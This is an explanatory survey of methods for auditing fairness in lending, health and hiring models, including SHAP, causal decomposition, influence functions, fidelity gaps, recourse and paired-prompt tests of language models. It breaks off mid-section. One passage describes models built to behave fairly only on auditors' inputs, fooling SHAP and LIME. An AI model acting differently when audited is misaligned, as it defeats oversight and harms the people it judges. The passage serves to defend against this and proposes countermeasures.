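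This test resembles a proxy test, which predicts the group from the inputs, but it counts only proxies that the model uses. For the original lender, both tests give an AUC of 0.65, because each type of postcode has its own contribution. If the lender allocated loans by lottery, every contribution would be zero and the inspector's AUC would fall to 0.5, while the proxy test's would stay at 0.65. Mougan and colleagues found the same contrast in a simulation with 10,000 records. When the model ignored the input linked to the group, tests based on the inputs raised a false alarm and the inspector did not.

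The inspector can also catch differences that an audit of outcomes misses. If the contributions follow the same pattern in both groups, their sums do too, so the model has demographic parity. But a model can also have demographic parity when the contributions differ, because the differences can cancel out. Mougan and colleagues trained a model to predict income from US census records and compared each pair of racial groups. The inspector separated the groups better than a test that used only the model's predictions. Its coefficients suggested that education was a strong proxy for race and weekly working hours a weaker one.

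They call passing this test "equal treatment". Ferrara, a co-author, writes that an inspector that beats chance proves that the model treats the groups differently. That claim is too strong if "treats differently" has its ordinary meaning. The original lender applies one rule to everyone but would still fail the test, because its applicants' postcodes differ by group.

A pass can also mislead. The inspectors in these experiments were logistic regressions, which detect contributions that are generally higher in one group. They would score 0.5 on the example with scores of ±1 and ±2, because the groups there differ only in spread.

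### Following the causal paths

A split by input leads to postcode and stops there. It does not explain why members of A live in prime postcodes twice as often. In *Fairness in Decision-Making* (2018), Junzhe Zhang and Elias Bareinboim divide a gap into three parts, according to how group membership and the decision come to be linked:

- **Direct effect:** the decision-maker responds to group membership itself.
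- **Indirect effect:** group membership affects something else, such as postcode, which affects the decision.
- **Spurious effect:** some third factor influences both group membership and the decision.

Their formula compares real approval rates with imagined ones. Let *a* be the approval rate of group A and *b* that of group B. Let *a*₁ be the rate for the members of A if the lender treated them as members of B but their postcodes stayed the same. Let *a*₂ be their rate if they had belonged to B all along, with whatever postcodes that would have given them. Then

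*a* − *b* = (*a* − *a*₁) + (*a*₁ − *a*₂) + (*a*₂ − *b*)

The three brackets are the direct, indirect and spurious effects. The lender ignores group membership, so *a*₁ is still 0.60 and the direct effect is zero. The value of *a*₂ depends on why the postcodes differ. Suppose landlords in prime postcodes used to turn away members of B. If the members of A had belonged to B, they would have had B's postcodes, so *a*₂ is 0.30. Suppose instead that the groups are two religions, and that people's region of birth influences both their religion and their postcode, but religion has no effect on where they live. Then *a*₂ is 0.60.

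| Why the postcodes differ | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlords turned away members of B | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Region of birth influences religion and postcode | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

The lender's 2,000 applications are the same in both cases, so the analyst has to supply the explanation as a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. The graph has to include group membership, everything through which it might affect the decision, and any common causes.

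Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus discuss where such a graph can come from in *The long road to fairer algorithms* (2020), reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's university course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. In one example, about work visas, a person's country influences both their religion and the visa decision. The data could look identical whether or not religion also affects the decision, so researchers need experiments or expert knowledge to tell which is the case. They might send health professionals two patient profiles that differ only in a name associated with an ethnic group. Kusner and Loftus warn that such experiments can underestimate discrimination, because few aspects of ethnicity are as easy to change as a name. They also advise analysts to check how much their conclusions would change if an unmeasured factor, such as racism among jurors, were stronger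 or weaker.

Ferrara describes CONDOR, a method for auditing rankings without access to the model's scoring rule. The auditor chooses the features relevant to the task. The method removes whatever those features predict from both the ranking and the group labels, then measures the association that remains. Applied to loan decisions with postcode as the relevant feature, it would find no remaining association for the original lender and a clear one for the second. As with any comparison of people who share a postcode, the conclusion depends heavily on whether postcode belongs among the relevant features.

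### Can race or sex be a cause?

The causal split depends on imagining that a person belonged to another group, and some scholars doubt that this makes sense for race or sex. In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland argued that a cause must be something that could in principle have been different for the same person, which he thought ruled out personal attributes. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's doubts about flip tests also apply here. If exclusion from certain neighbourhoods is part of what defines a racial group, changing a person's race while keeping their neighbourhood fixed would produce a description that fits no one.

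Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal graphs, rejects the premise that a cause must be open to manipulation. James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed in 2011 that researchers study perceived race rather than race itself, starting from the moment when a decision-maker first perceives it. An experimenter can change perceived race by changing the name on an application. Maya Sen and Omar Wasow suggested in 2016 that race is a bundle of elements, some of which, such as neighbourhood or dialect, can change while others stay the same.

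Greiner and Rubin's reply works well for direct effects, because an auditor can test whether a group label changes what the lender does with an application. It works less well for indirect effects, such as those involving postcodes, because applicants had their postcodes before the lender saw them. Sen and Wasow's approach seems better for these effects. An auditor can ask how much of the gap would remain if landlords had not turned away members of B. This question is about a particular practice that could have been different, and it doesn't require imagining an applicant with another race.

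### Tracing the gap to training records

A disparity may also come from particular records in the training data. The obvious test is to remove some records, retrain the model and repeat the audit, but this takes too long when there are thousands of candidates. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. If *F* is a measure of unfairness, removing the training example *z* changes it by about

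(1/*n*) · ∇*F*(θ)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ)

Here *n* is the number of training examples, and θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training sets. The rest is easiest to read from right to left:

- **∇*L*(*z*, θ)** is the rate at which the model's error on *z* changes as the parameters move. It captures how hard *z* was pulling on them.
- ***H*⁻¹** converts that pull into a movement. *H*, the Hessian, measures how sharply the average error curves upwards around the trained parameters. Where the curve is shallow, one example can move the parameters further.
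- **∇*F*(θ)ᵀ** converts the movement of the parameters into a change in unfairness.

Training stops when the changes that individual examples would make to the parameters cancel out. If one example is removed, the remaining changes no longer cancel out, and the formula estimates how far the parameters must move before they do again. The estimate assumes that this distance is small.

Suppose the lender uses its 900 past loans to fit a new model that estimates one repayment rate for each group. The error on each loan is half the squared difference between the estimate and the label, which is 1 for "repaid" and 0 for "default". As in the earlier example, staff have wrongly recorded 30 of group B's 240 repaid loans as defaults. The model therefore estimates 0.80 for A and 0.70 for B, and *F*, the gap between the two estimates, is 0.10.

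For one of B's recorded defaults, the pull is 0.70 − 0 = 0.70. B supplies a third of the loans, so *H* is 1/3 for B's estimate and *H*⁻¹ is 3. Raising B's estimate narrows the gap by the same amount, so ∇*F* is −1. Removing this record would change the gap by (1/900) × (−1) × 3 × 0.70 = −0.0023.

For all 30 mistaken records, the individual influences add up to −0.070. Retraining without them would give B an estimate of 210 ÷ 270 = 0.778, so the true change in the gap is −0.078. The error is small here, but it grows as the analyst removes more records. A more serious limit is that all 90 of B's recorded defaults have the same influence, although 60 are genuine, so the formula can identify records that affect the gap but can't show which of them are wrong.

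### Gopher

A list of influential records is hard to interpret. Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging*, present a system called Gopher, which searches for groups of records that a short description can pick out, such as "women aged 45 or over". It measures a group's responsibility for the bias as the proportion of the bias that disappears without it:

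responsibility = (*F* before removal − *F* after removal) ÷ *F* before removal

Gopher starts with single conditions, such as "aged 45 or over", and discards any that cover too few records, usually under 5%. It then combines conditions, and keeps a combination only if its estimated responsibility is higher than that of either part. It ranks the surviving groups by responsibility divided by their share of the data, which favours small groups with large effects, and skips any that overlap too much with a higher-ranked group. The search uses influence estimates that allow for some interaction between records. Pradhan and colleagues then retrained the model without each top group to measure the real change.

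| Training data | Group removed | Share of records | Reduction in bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit records | Women aged 45 or over | 5.0% | 55.2% |
| German credit records | Men aged 45 or over who had duly repaid all credit | 6.25% | 35.8% |
| US income records | Divorced or separated women aged 45 or over | 6.27% | 11.0% |

In the German data, the bias favours older people. Most of the older people in the top groups were labelled good credit risks, so removing them weakened the link between age and a good rating. Pradhan and colleagues define a "root cause" as any set of records whose removal reduces the bias without reversing it. This is a weak sense of "cause", because all those labels could be correct.

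The income data provide a harder test because they have a known flaw. The records give household income for married people, and more of the married people are men, so men appear to earn more than they do. Removing all married people, about 47% of the records, eliminates nearly all the bias, yet this group was not among Gopher's top results. Pradhan and colleagues attribute this to a low ranking score. By the measured reductions in bias, however, the group would score about 2.1 (nearly 100% ÷ 47%), compared with 1.5 for the top result. Inaccurate estimates may partly explain the group's absence, since the researchers report that influence functions greatly underestimated the effect of removing groups of records from this model, a small neural network.

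Gopher can also find changes to records, rather than deletions, that reduce bias. Changing the records of older women in the German data to those of younger men before training reduced the bias by 42.0%, somewhat less than deleting them did. Such an edit helps show which details of a record matter, but it does not correct the data.

### Newer work on influence

Much of the later research concerns errors from adding up individual influences to estimate a group's effect. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) cites several studies in which such sums were inaccurate. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, point out that a total near zero can mean either that no record matters or that large effects cancel out. They sort a group's records into clusters with similar estimated effects and calculate a separate weight for each cluster. This method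 predicted the effect of removing a group better than a plain sum did. Their tests used image classifiers and measured errors on single images, so it is still unknown how much the method would improve a fairness investigation.

Other researchers use influence to repair a model. *IFFair* (2025) adds up each training example's influence on the members of each group and then reweights the examples. *The Approximate Fisher Influence Function* (2024) removes the examples that it estimates harm fairness. Removing them made models markedly fairer on three standard datasets, with little loss of performance. The usual calculation, which is based on the Hessian, did about as well in the main tests but failed under some other settings.

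Influence functions also need a model whose error changes smoothly with its parameters. One alternative is machine unlearning, a set of techniques for removing a training example's effect from a model without retraining it from scratch. According to *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026), Surve and Pradhan have used it to find the part of the training data that contributes most to a model's unfairness.

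In *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026) test whether the prediction for one person would have been different if a few training labels had been different. Their method ranks the labels most likely to matter, flips some of them and retrains the network. On four larger datasets, the method changed the prediction for 9% to 22% of the people tested by flipping at most 0.1% of the labels. Flipping randomly chosen labels changed it for 2.5% to 7.5%. On a small credit dataset, where they could try flipping each label in turn, one changed label was enough to alter the prediction for 38 of 182 people, and the method found all 38. They had hoped to compare it with influence functions, but these took from about one hour to 70 hours per person on a small dataset about students.

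The result is useful to someone who suspects that biased labels affected a decision, because it shows that the decision rested on very few records, but it does not show that those labels were wrong. Chance also complicates attribution, because standard methods ignore random differences between training runs. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating how the whole range of possible results would shift if the training data changed.

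None of these methods would explain the original lender's 30-point gap, because its loan book contains no link between postcode and group. The important records, those of the refused applicants who would have repaid, do not exist, so an analyst cannot remove or relabel them.

### When the model predicts the wrong thing

The best-known case of a disparity traced to its cause involves a commercial program that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had both the program's scores and patients' medical and spending records, a combination that outside auditors rarely get.

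The audit compared Black and White patients with the same risk score, who should have been about equally ill if the score measured need. The Black patients were considerably sicker and had more signs of uncontrolled illness. Among patients whose scores were high enough for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8.

The researchers then looked for where the difference arose. The program did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. But its developers had trained it to predict cost as a stand-in for need. Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill White patients. The program predicted this lower spending accurately, and its predictions therefore understated how ill Black patients were. Selecting patients by illness instead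 would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

This is label bias, and feature attributions alone would not have revealed it. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one cost $10,000 to treat last year and the other, who had trouble getting appointments, cost $7,000. The program predicts lower spending for the second patient. SHAP would correctly attribute much of the difference to her lower past costs, and both the prediction and the explanation would look sensible to an analyst. The contributions add up to predicted cost, and the calculation includes no measure of how ill she is. An analyst could split the racial gap in scores among the inputs and still not learn that Black patients' scores were too low for their health. Deck and colleagues quote Alikhademi and colleagues, who similarly found that LIME, another attribution method,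 could not detect problems of biased data.

A search of the training records could fail for the same reason. If the analyst measured unfairness by errors in predicted cost, Gopher would have almost no disparity to explain. Obermeyer and colleagues needed a second measure, health, that did not depend on spending.

An input can improve predictions of the label while worsening predictions of the true outcome. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows how this can happen with arrests. If two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because each one was more likely to lead to an arrest. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person is also less likely to offend in future, but may be more likely to be arrested.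 In that case, a model trained on arrests will use neighbourhood to raise the score of the lower-risk person.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues studied models in which an input has a linear effect. They prove that leaving the input out improves predictions of the true outcome if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, it is positively correlated with the label and negatively correlated with the true outcome, or the reverse. If neighbourhood were such an input, an attribution method would correctly show that it matters to the model, but not that it pushes the score the wrong way. The condition is hard to check because researchers usually cannot observe the true outcome. When Zanger-Tishler and colleagues applied the idea to 25,918 real felony cases, they had to simulate the true offences.

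When a dataset records several outcomes, an analyst can compare them as possible labels. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests a tool called AEquity on the health data from the Obermeyer study, comparing total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions in a race-balanced sample of 1,024 patients. A tool like this can help an analyst choose the least biased label, but only from the outcomes that were recorded.

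### When the answers differ

| Where the investigator looks | Evidence needed | Result | Main assumption | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Queries to the model, people's inputs and groups | A share of the gap for each input | The chosen way of handling linked inputs suits the question | Why an input differs between groups |
| Causal paths | The same data and a causal graph | Direct, indirect and spurious effects | The graph is right, and group membership can be a cause | Causes left out of the graph |
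| Training records | The training data and the model's parameters | Records whose removal narrows the gap | Removing them changes the model only slightly | Records that nobody collected |
| Labels | A second measure of the true outcome | The difference between the label and that outcome | The second measure is less biased than the label | Faults in the rest of the system |

Some disagreements arise because the methods measure different things. For the original lender, the split by input points to postcode, the causal analysis points to past landlords or region of birth, and the search of the training records finds nothing. These results are compatible because the first describes what would happen if the model's inputs changed, the second what would have happened if people's circumstances had been different, and the third what would happen if the lender deleted some of its records.

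Other disagreements come from misreading a result. For example, the conditional version of SHAP assigns 0.15 of the original lender's gap to group membership, while the direct causal effect is zero. Both figures are correct, but only the causal one shows whether the lender responds to an applicant's group.

The choice matters most when the answers suggest different repairs. In the health case, a split by input could have led the developers to delete past spending from the inputs. The model would still have been predicting cost, and could have recovered much of the same information from patients' other records. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the program's manufacturer to address the problem itself by changing the label to a mixture of health and cost. This reduced the excess of illness among Black patients at the same score by 84%. They could measure that improvement because they checked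 the program against patients' health. Checking only how well it predicted cost would not have shown that the original program needed repair.

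## Are explanations equally accurate for every group?

An analyst who uses explanations to estimate how much each of a model's inputs contributes to a disparity assumes that those explanations are accurate. Many explanations are approximations of a model too complicated to understand directly, and an approximation can match the model well for one group and badly for another.

### Fidelity and the fidelity gap

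Fidelity is how closely a simplified explanation matches the model it explains. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, define it for a model *B*, an explanation *E* and *N* people as

fidelity = (1/*N*) Σ *L*(*B*(*x*ᵢ), *E*(*x*ᵢ))

Here *L* scores how well the two outputs for person *i* agree. If *L* is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, fidelity is the share of the model's decisions that the explanation reproduces. The formula does not use true outcomes, so an explanation can have perfect fidelity to an inaccurate model. A fidelity gap is a difference in fidelity between groups.

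The original lender's rule is simple enough for an explanation to reproduce exactly. One lender from the earlier comparison is harder to explain. It approves everyone from a prime postcode, plus 300 of the 700 group B applicants who live elsewhere. Suppose someone explains its model as "approve prime postcodes and refuse the rest".

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions the explanation reproduces | 1,000 of 1,000 | 700 of 1,000 | 1,700 of 2,000 |
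| Fidelity | 100% | 70% | 85% |
| Actual approval rate | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Approval rate implied by the explanation | 60% | 30% | 45% |

An average fidelity of 85% might look acceptable, but it hides a gap of 30 percentage points. The explanation also implies that the lender approves A twice as often as B, when the rates are equal. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the two kinds of error are linked:

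gap in approvals under *E* − gap in approvals under *B* = mean of (*E* − *B*) in A − mean of (*E* − *B*) in B

In the example, both sides equal 0.30. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in this formula. If the explanation had wrongly approved 150 people in B and wrongly refused another 150, its fidelity for B would still be 70%, but the implied approval rate would be correct.

### The first measurements

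Balagopalan and colleagues measured fidelity gaps on four datasets. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression (a simple linear model) and a neural network, then explained both with SHAP, LIME, a shallow decision tree and a generalized additive model. LIME fits a small linear model around one person's case, while the decision tree and the additive model approximate the whole model.

| Prediction | Groups | LIME, logistic regression | LIME, neural network | Decision tree, neural network |
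|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | Sex | 2.4 | 20.6 | 3.4 |
| Passing the bar exam | Race (five groups) | 1.5 | 12.2 | 7.4 |
| Death in intensive care | Sex | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Reoffending | Race (two groups) | 0.3 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

The figures are gaps in percentage points, averaged over every pair of groups. The largest is well above the gap of "up to 7%" between subgroups given in the paper's introduction. The smallest group did not always have the worst explanations.

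SHAP had no gap in accuracy between groups when it used all the inputs, because its contributions always add up to the model's output. Gaps appeared when the researchers limited it to a few inputs, as people often do to keep an explanation readable. LIME's gaps also grew with fewer inputs.

In *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) independently studied the same question using data on credit, student performance and reoffending. One of their tests makes small random changes to every input outside the explanation's top five. If the model's prediction changes a lot, the explanation has missed something important. They also checked whether explanations stayed the same for similar people, whether repeated runs agreed, and how many inputs each explanation listed.

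Across six explanation methods and two types of model, 30 of 162 comparisons (18.5%) showed a significant difference between groups. The share was 30.6% for the test with random changes. Chance alone would produce about eight significant differences of the 162 at the usual 5% level. Each comparison used only five runs, so the tests could easily have missed smaller differences.

Here SHAP was among the methods that most often showed disparities. This is compatible with the zero gaps in the other study, because contributions can add up to the right output and still rank the inputs poorly. An auditor who reports "high fidelity" should state which test the explanation passed.

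Explanations can differ between groups without being faulty. Dai and colleagues point out that if a model uses more inputs for one group than for another, an accurate explanation has to be longer for the first group.

### Suspected causes and attempted repairs

One likely cause is that a linear explanation can describe a linear model exactly but can only approximate a neural network, and the approximation may be worse where one group's cases are concentrated. In both studies, gaps in fidelity tended to be larger or more frequent for neural networks.

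Balagopalan and colleagues also suspected that inputs carrying information about group membership contribute to the gaps. In the intensive care data, they kept only ten inputs, from which a model could barely predict the patient's sex (an AUC of 0.54). The accuracy gaps fell to between 0 and 0.6 points, but gaps of up to 6.6 points remained for decision trees when they measured fidelity by AUC, which depends on how the explanation ranks people.

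Making the underlying model fairer had mixed effects. On the bar exam data, it cut the decision tree's accuracy gap from 7.4 to 0.8 points but raised its AUC gap from 5.8 to 7.0. The smaller accuracy gap may mean little, because getting close to equal pass rates required a model that predicted a pass for over 99% of students, and such a model is easy to imitate for any group.

The researchers also tried to improve the explanations directly. They trained LIME's small models twice, giving extra weight the second time to the cases the first attempt got wrong. This narrowed the gaps for neural networks on three of the four datasets. Training decision trees on equal numbers from each group did not help on most datasets.

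To estimate the practical harm, the researchers simulated a law school admissions officer who relies on a model and its explanations. Larger fidelity gaps led to larger differences in the accuracy of decisions about men and women. With about 60,000 applicants a year, they estimated more than 200 additional wrong decisions, or roughly one for every 300 applicants. The estimate is speculative because their figures for how explanations affect people came from experiments with a different task.

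### Explanations of text

In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) extended the question to language models that classify text. They scored six explanation methods on seven measures of quality, using sentences such as "She takes her to a hospital" and "He takes her to a hospital". Of 5,040 runs, 72.4% showed a significant difference in scores between male and female sentences, and 54.8% showed one that was at least "small" by the usual statistical standard.

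The differences persisted when the researchers trained two models from scratch on balanced sentence pairs, and they concluded that the explanation methods contribute to the differences. That experiment is not decisive, because the models' task was to identify gender. A model could learn to detect female words and output "male" when there are none, and accurate explanations would then differ between the two kinds of sentence. The results on COMPAS records, where the models predicted reoffending, are more informative. In those tests, 63% of runs showed a significant difference on measures that delete words entirely, but fewer than 40% did on measures that only partly mask them.

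Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, compared explanations of hate speech predictions with the words that human readers had marked as evidence. The explanations matched those words more closely for posts about some groups than others, and reducing only the bias in the predictions did not remove the difference. This comparison measures plausibility, or agreement with human judgement, rather than fidelity to the model, because an explanation can highlight the words a person would choose even if the model relied on others.

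Errors can also enter when software turns an explanation into prose. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) tested language models that describe SHAP scores in words. For predictions about whether students would pass a course, two of the models tended to invent risks when all three of the highest-scoring inputs favoured passing. All three favoured passing for 44% of students in poor health and 25% of the others. One model's descriptions were accurate 83% of the time for students in poor health and 92% for the rest, though it hadn't been told to treat them differently.

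Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked five language models to justify the same decision about two people who differed only in a demographic cue, such as a name. The justifications differed in length by 30 words on average, and all eight measures of length, tone and style showed significant differences. However, the test checks only whether the absolute difference is greater than zero, and almost any change in wording produces such a difference. Comparing two names from the same group would show how much the justifications vary when the group stays the same.

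### Unequal recourse

An accurate explanation can still be harder for one group to act on. Researchers use "recourse" to mean a refused applicant's ability to get approved by making the change that a counterfactual explanation suggests.

Suppose a lender approves everyone with a credit score of at least 600, and refuses 400 of the 1,000 applicants in each of two groups, A and B. The refused applicants score 580 on average in group A and 540 in group B. The model has demographic parity, but the average refused applicant needs 20 more points in A and 60 more in B.

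Comparing average costs among refused applicants can also hide a difference, as Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden*, point out, because it ignores how many people each group has to bear those costs. They propose two other measures:

- **Expected cost:** average cost among refused people × (1 − approval rate)
- **Social burden:** average cost among refused people who qualify × (1 − true positive rate)

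The original lender would give every refused applicant the same advice, which is to move to a prime postcode. Counting one move as a cost of 1 gives:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost among refused applicants | 1 | 1 |
| Expected cost | 1 × 0.40 = 0.40 | 1 × 0.70 = 0.70 |
| Social burden | 1 × 200/680 = 0.29 | 1 × 350/590 = 0.59 |

The usual comparison shows no difference, but the social burden is twice as high in B. If landlords in prime postcodes turn away members of B, moving also costs them more than 1, and the true difference is larger. Equal true positive rates would not guarantee equal burdens either, because the cost for each person could still differ.

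Barrainkua and colleagues also developed a training method that aims to lower the burden on the worst-off group without using group labels. In their experiments, it reduced the burden for every group without lowering overall accuracy.

Cavus and Yardimci (2026), in *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, tested whether making decisions fairer also evens out recourse, meaning the changes refused people would need to make to be accepted. They generated 3,357 counterfactuals for refused people in five datasets on credit and income. Reweighting, a common repair that gives some training records more influence than others, reduced the ratio between groups' true positive rates from 1.33 to exactly 1 in a logistic regression on home equity loans. Across all five datasets, however, the average gap between groups in how much people had to change rose from 0.0076 to 0.0121. Both gaps are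 small on a scale from 0 to 1.

Cavus and Yardimci favour a different repair, duplicating or removing training records near the model's cutoff. This roughly halved the gap in how far past the cutoff the suggested changes took people. They say it improves both kinds of fairness, but in their results on the income data, it moved the logistic regression's ratio of true positive rates for women and men from 0.93 to 1.77, far outside the range of 0.80 to 1.25 that they treat as acceptable.

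The gaps between groups depended more on the method of finding counterfactuals than on the type of model. The method with the largest gaps looks for the most similar person whom the model accepted, so it may give distant suggestions to a group with few accepted members in the data. A method that builds new profiles had gaps close to zero. One lender could therefore give a group harder advice than another lender with the same model, because they chose different software.

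### Can black-box explanations certify fair reasoning?

Popoola and Sheppard (2026) surveyed more than 300 publications in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. They argue that a model can pass every standard test of its outcomes and still reason unfairly, and that explanations based only on inputs and outputs cannot rule this out. They add that measuring the fairness of explanations from observed data requires causal assumptions.

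When base rates are equal, a model can pass every outcome test while judging each group by different facts. Suppose a lender judges members of group A by income and members of group B by savings. Half of each group has a high income, half has high savings, and both facts predict repayment equally well in both groups. The lender's approval, error and repayment rates are then the same for both groups, but an applicant with a high income and low savings gets a loan only if they belong to A. When base rates differ, an imperfect model generally cannot pass every outcome test.

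The claim about causal assumptions is weaker. Popoola and Sheppard define explanations *E* as fair if, for any groups *a* and *b*,

P(*E* | relevant inputs, group *a*) = P(*E* | relevant inputs, group *b*)

In other words, people who are alike in every relevant respect should receive the same mix of explanations whatever their group. They argue that testing this requires knowing what explanation the same person would have received as a member of another group. But the definition compares different people, and an auditor can observe both sides of it. The original lender's 2,000 applications are enough:

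| Is postcode a relevant input? | SHAP version | Explanations compared | Fair by the definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Interventional | Prime postcode: +0.55 in both groups; other: −0.45 in both | Yes |
| Yes | Conditional | Prime postcode: +0.475 in A, +0.625 in B | No |
| No, it is a proxy | Interventional | +0.55 for 60% of A and 30% of B | No |

The answer depends on the explanation method and on whether postcode counts as relevant. None of these calculations needs a causal graph, though one could help someone decide whether postcode is relevant. A graph would be essential for a different question, such as what explanation an applicant would have received if they had grown up in the other group.

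Popoola and Sheppard's formal proof instead relies on a hypothetical model that discriminates in normal use but behaves fairly on the inputs an auditor submits. An explanation method that uses only the model's answers to those inputs cannot distinguish it from a fair model. They describe experiments by Slack and colleagues in which models fooled SHAP and LIME in this way. Causal knowledge would not solve the problem, because an auditor who knew exactly why the two groups live in different postcodes still could not tell that the lender's model behaved differently during the audit. The same trick could defeat a fairness audit that relied on those inputs.

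The proof also conflicts with the definition, which bases a model's fairness on its explanations. If each person's explanation is the same for both models, then by that definition both models are fair or both are unfair. The proof makes sense only if "unfair" refers to how the model treats people in normal use.

If the deployed model gives auditors the same outputs it gives other users, queries can in principle reveal any case in which changing the group changes the output, but not internal steps that never affect an output. A program might look up an applicant's group and then apply the same rule to everyone. White-box access could expose that lookup, though it is hard to see whom the lookup would harm.

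Popoola and Sheppard are therefore right that black-box explanations cannot guarantee fair reasoning, especially if a developer is dishonest. But they go too far in presenting causal assumptions as the only solution.

### What an auditor can still measure

An auditor can first run past applications through the model and compare its outputs with the recorded decisions. A mismatch would suggest that the lender supplied a different model for the audit. Realistic test cases also help, because the model in Popoola and Sheppard's proof behaves fairly only on inputs that look like audit tests.

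An auditor who can query the model and knows each applicant's group can measure fidelity separately for each group, without knowing who would repay. For recourse, the auditor can submit each suggested change to check that it leads to approval, then compare how difficult the changes are expected to be for each group. Social burden is harder to assess because measuring it requires knowing which refused applicants would have repaid.

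The inspector test, which predicts group membership from SHAP contributions, is another option. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) derives guarantees for this kind of audit from the mathematical properties of Shapley values, without a causal graph. Ferrara found the test more stable with SHAP than with LIME on simulated data.

None of these measurements shows whether people in each group can understand an explanation and act on it. Popoola and Sheppard found no existing metric for this, so an auditor would have to test the explanations with the people who receive them.

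## What changes when the system is a large language model?

Suppose the invented lender replaces its postcode rule with a large language model, a program trained first to predict the next word in vast amounts of text and then to follow instructions. Staff paste in each application and ask whether to approve it. An auditor can still count approvals by group. But the same model may also summarise an applicant's file or answer questions about debt, and the auditor can't assess that text by counting approvals.

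A general chatbot is even harder to audit. People ask it for essays, recipes and medical advice, so there is no pool of applicants to divide into groups and no single type of decision to count. Developers seldom release the training text. Feature attribution remains possible, but in the hate speech experiments its scores tracked unfairness much less closely for the larger language model than for the small one. Asking for reasons is easier, though, because a language model can write them out.

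### Paired prompts

Auditors can invent applicants to replace the missing ones. They write a prompt, change only a name or another cue, and compare the outputs. This is the flip test applied to text. Economists have long tested employers the same way, by sending out fictitious applications under different names.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) copied the design of one such experiment, in which US employers called back applicants with distinctively White names 1.6 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names. The researchers told 14 language models to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles for real entry-level job postings. The profiles in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a Black-sounding name and the other a White-sounding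 one.

Only pairs with different decisions affect the gap. For GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, the answer was "yes" only for the White name in 953 pairs and only for the Black name in 443:

gap = (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 0.0212, or 2.12 percentage points

McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain such an imbalance:

χ² = (|953 − 443| − 1)² ÷ (953 + 443) = 185.6

If names made no difference on average, a value above 3.84 would occur about 5% of the time. The four pairs for each posting are not fully independent, but a method that accounted for this gave the same conclusion.

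No model released since 2024 significantly favoured White names or men. Most favoured Black names or women, as these examples show:

| Model | "Yes" rate for White names minus Black names | "Yes" rate for men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 points | +1.92 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

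Neither of GPT-5.4-mini's gaps is statistically significant. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first reversed the bias and then moved it towards zero. That is plausible, but they had only one model from 2023 and did not examine how any of the models were trained.

A small gap can also hide many changed decisions. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of them, although its gap was only 3.01 points. Roughly 2,180 of those pairs favoured the Black name and 1,460 the White one. Some of these changes may reflect particular names more than race.

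Paired prompts, like other flip tests, would not show that a language model was simply following the lender's old postcode rule, so the lender also needs to audit the actual decisions.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) added a patient's demographic details to clinical questions and found that 1,097 of 5,400 answers (20.3%) changed, though the medical facts stayed the same. A change can be fair when age or sex is relevant to the diagnosis, so someone with medical knowledge has to review the changes. An auditor should also check how often answers change when the same prompt is repeated, because many models choose their words partly at random.

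### Realistic context

A model that passes a simple paired test can still fail a more realistic one. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) began with prompts like those in which earlier researchers had found little bias. Each prompt contained a résumé and one of four instructions not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks then added the employer's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page.

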